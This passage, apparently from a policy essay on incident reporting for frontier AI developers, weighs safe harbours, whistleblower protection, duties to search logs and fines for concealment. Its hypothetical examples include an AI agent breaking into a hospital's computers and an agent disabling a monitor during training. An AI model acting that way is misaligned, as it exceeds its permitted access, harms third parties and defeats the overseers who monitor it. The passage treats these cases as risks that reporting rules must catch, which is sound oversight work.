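| Specify which data developers must preserve | Deleting evidence becomes a violation |
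| Pilot safe harbours | Reporting costs less |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Reporting costs more, but every developer learns from it |

Independent investigations and compulsory repairs would discourage reporting if a government introduced them alone. They would work better alongside a wider duty to report and a safe harbour, as GovAI proposes.

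Wei and Heim describe evidence that gaps in a reporting duty change what companies report. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This result is encouraging for GovAI's proposal to widen the reporting duty, though a stolen customer file is easier to define than a near miss by an AI agent.

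Whistleblower protection makes employees more likely to reveal a hidden failure. If 20 employees know about the failure and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. In the earlier example, that raises the expected cost of concealment to about $8 million, well above the $3 million cost of reporting. The developer could respond by telling fewer people, and if only five employees knew, the chance would fall to about 10%.

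SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It mainly covers disclosures to authorities or within the company about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53. It probably would not have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki, although other employment law might have helped them. A broader rule would protect any employee or contractor who tells a regulator about an incident, even one that caused no harm.

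None of this helps if nobody at the company looked for failures. A regulator can require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and search them regularly, using the methods described earlier. A duty to search is much easier to enforce than a duty to report a particular failure, because an auditor can check whether the search took place without finding the failure first. If an annual audit had a 90% chance of noticing a missing search, a $1 million fine would amount to an expected fine of $900,000, nine times the figure for a hidden failure. Developers may run a superficial search just to satisfy the auditor, so the audit should test the search with failures planted by an outsider.

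Penalties for concealment should also be heavier than penalties for the failure itself. If reporting costs $3 million, the chance of discovery is 10%, and discovery would not harm the developer's reputation, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $27 million to make reporting cheaper. That is far above both California's maximum and the $500,000 that Cruise agreed to pay for its false crash report. A government should introduce such fines only with a duty to search for failures, or developers will have even more reason not to look. It should also define concealment as knowing about a failure and missing the deadline to report it, so that errors in an honest first report do not count.

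Fines have to survive appeals, a problem that a bond could partly avoid. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay money in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in reporting in good faith. But somebody still has to discover bad faith before withholding the money.

### Giving credit for searching

A committee can remove part of the problem without a new law by comparing the highest failure rate that is plausible given each company's evidence, rather than the number of failures each company reports.

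Company A found 16 failures in a million runs. That count is compatible with a rate that would produce about 24 finds, and dividing by Company A's recall of 0.8 gives an upper limit of about 30 failures per million runs. Company B found none in 20,000 runs, but with a recall of 0.5, the rule of three gives it an upper limit of 300 per million. By this measure, Company B needs to provide more evidence than Company A.

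Company B would gain by searching more, even if it found failures. If it searched 200,000 runs and found two, its limit would fall from 300 to about 63 per million. A committee that restricts systems according to this limit rewards such a search, which it would penalize if it simply counted failures.

Developers could still cheat by choosing easy runs or overstating their recall, so an outsider should choose the runs and plant the test cases. The committee should also record how long each developer keeps its logs and how many days pass between finding a failure and telling the people affected. These figures are more useful than a company's description of its own efforts, which can be too vague to compare with another company's. When the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety, surveyed them about incident response, OpenAI replied that it "has developed and continues to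 improve incident response programs".

### Does a safe harbour protect negligence?

A safe harbour can let a careless company escape punishment. Suppose a developer skips a basic check that its test environment has no internet connection, its agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the developer reports this the next day. If reporting brings immunity from fines, the company pays the state nothing for a failure it could have prevented cheaply. Competitors that paid for the check may reasonably feel cheated.

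Limiting the protection would address much of this objection. It could stop a regulator from fining the developer on the basis of its own report, while leaving the hospital free to sue for its losses. It could exclude deliberate misconduct, late reports and repeated failures of the same kind. A developer that reported a missing check in March and skipped it again in June would have no protection for the second failure. The protection could also lapse if the developer withheld logs or did not fix the fault.

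A safe harbour should not prevent a committee from restricting a dangerous system, which limits how far it can encourage reporting. If a developer's main fear is a restriction on its main product, removing fines will not persuade it to report. The committee can reduce this fear by promising in advance to choose the narrowest restriction that controls the risk and to lift it when the developer shows that a repair works. A developer that hid the failure would lose this benefit, because the committee could no longer rely on its evidence.

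Immunity for developers who report failures would still leave some negligence unpunished. That is easier to justify for failures that only the developer can see, such as an agent disabling a monitor during training, than for a break-in that the victim would have noticed anyway. A two-year pilot could limit immunity to those hidden failures, with auditors searching a sample of logs before and after. The government should keep the immunity if developers report a larger share of the failures that auditors find, and otherwise end it, since it would have given up fines without improving reporting.
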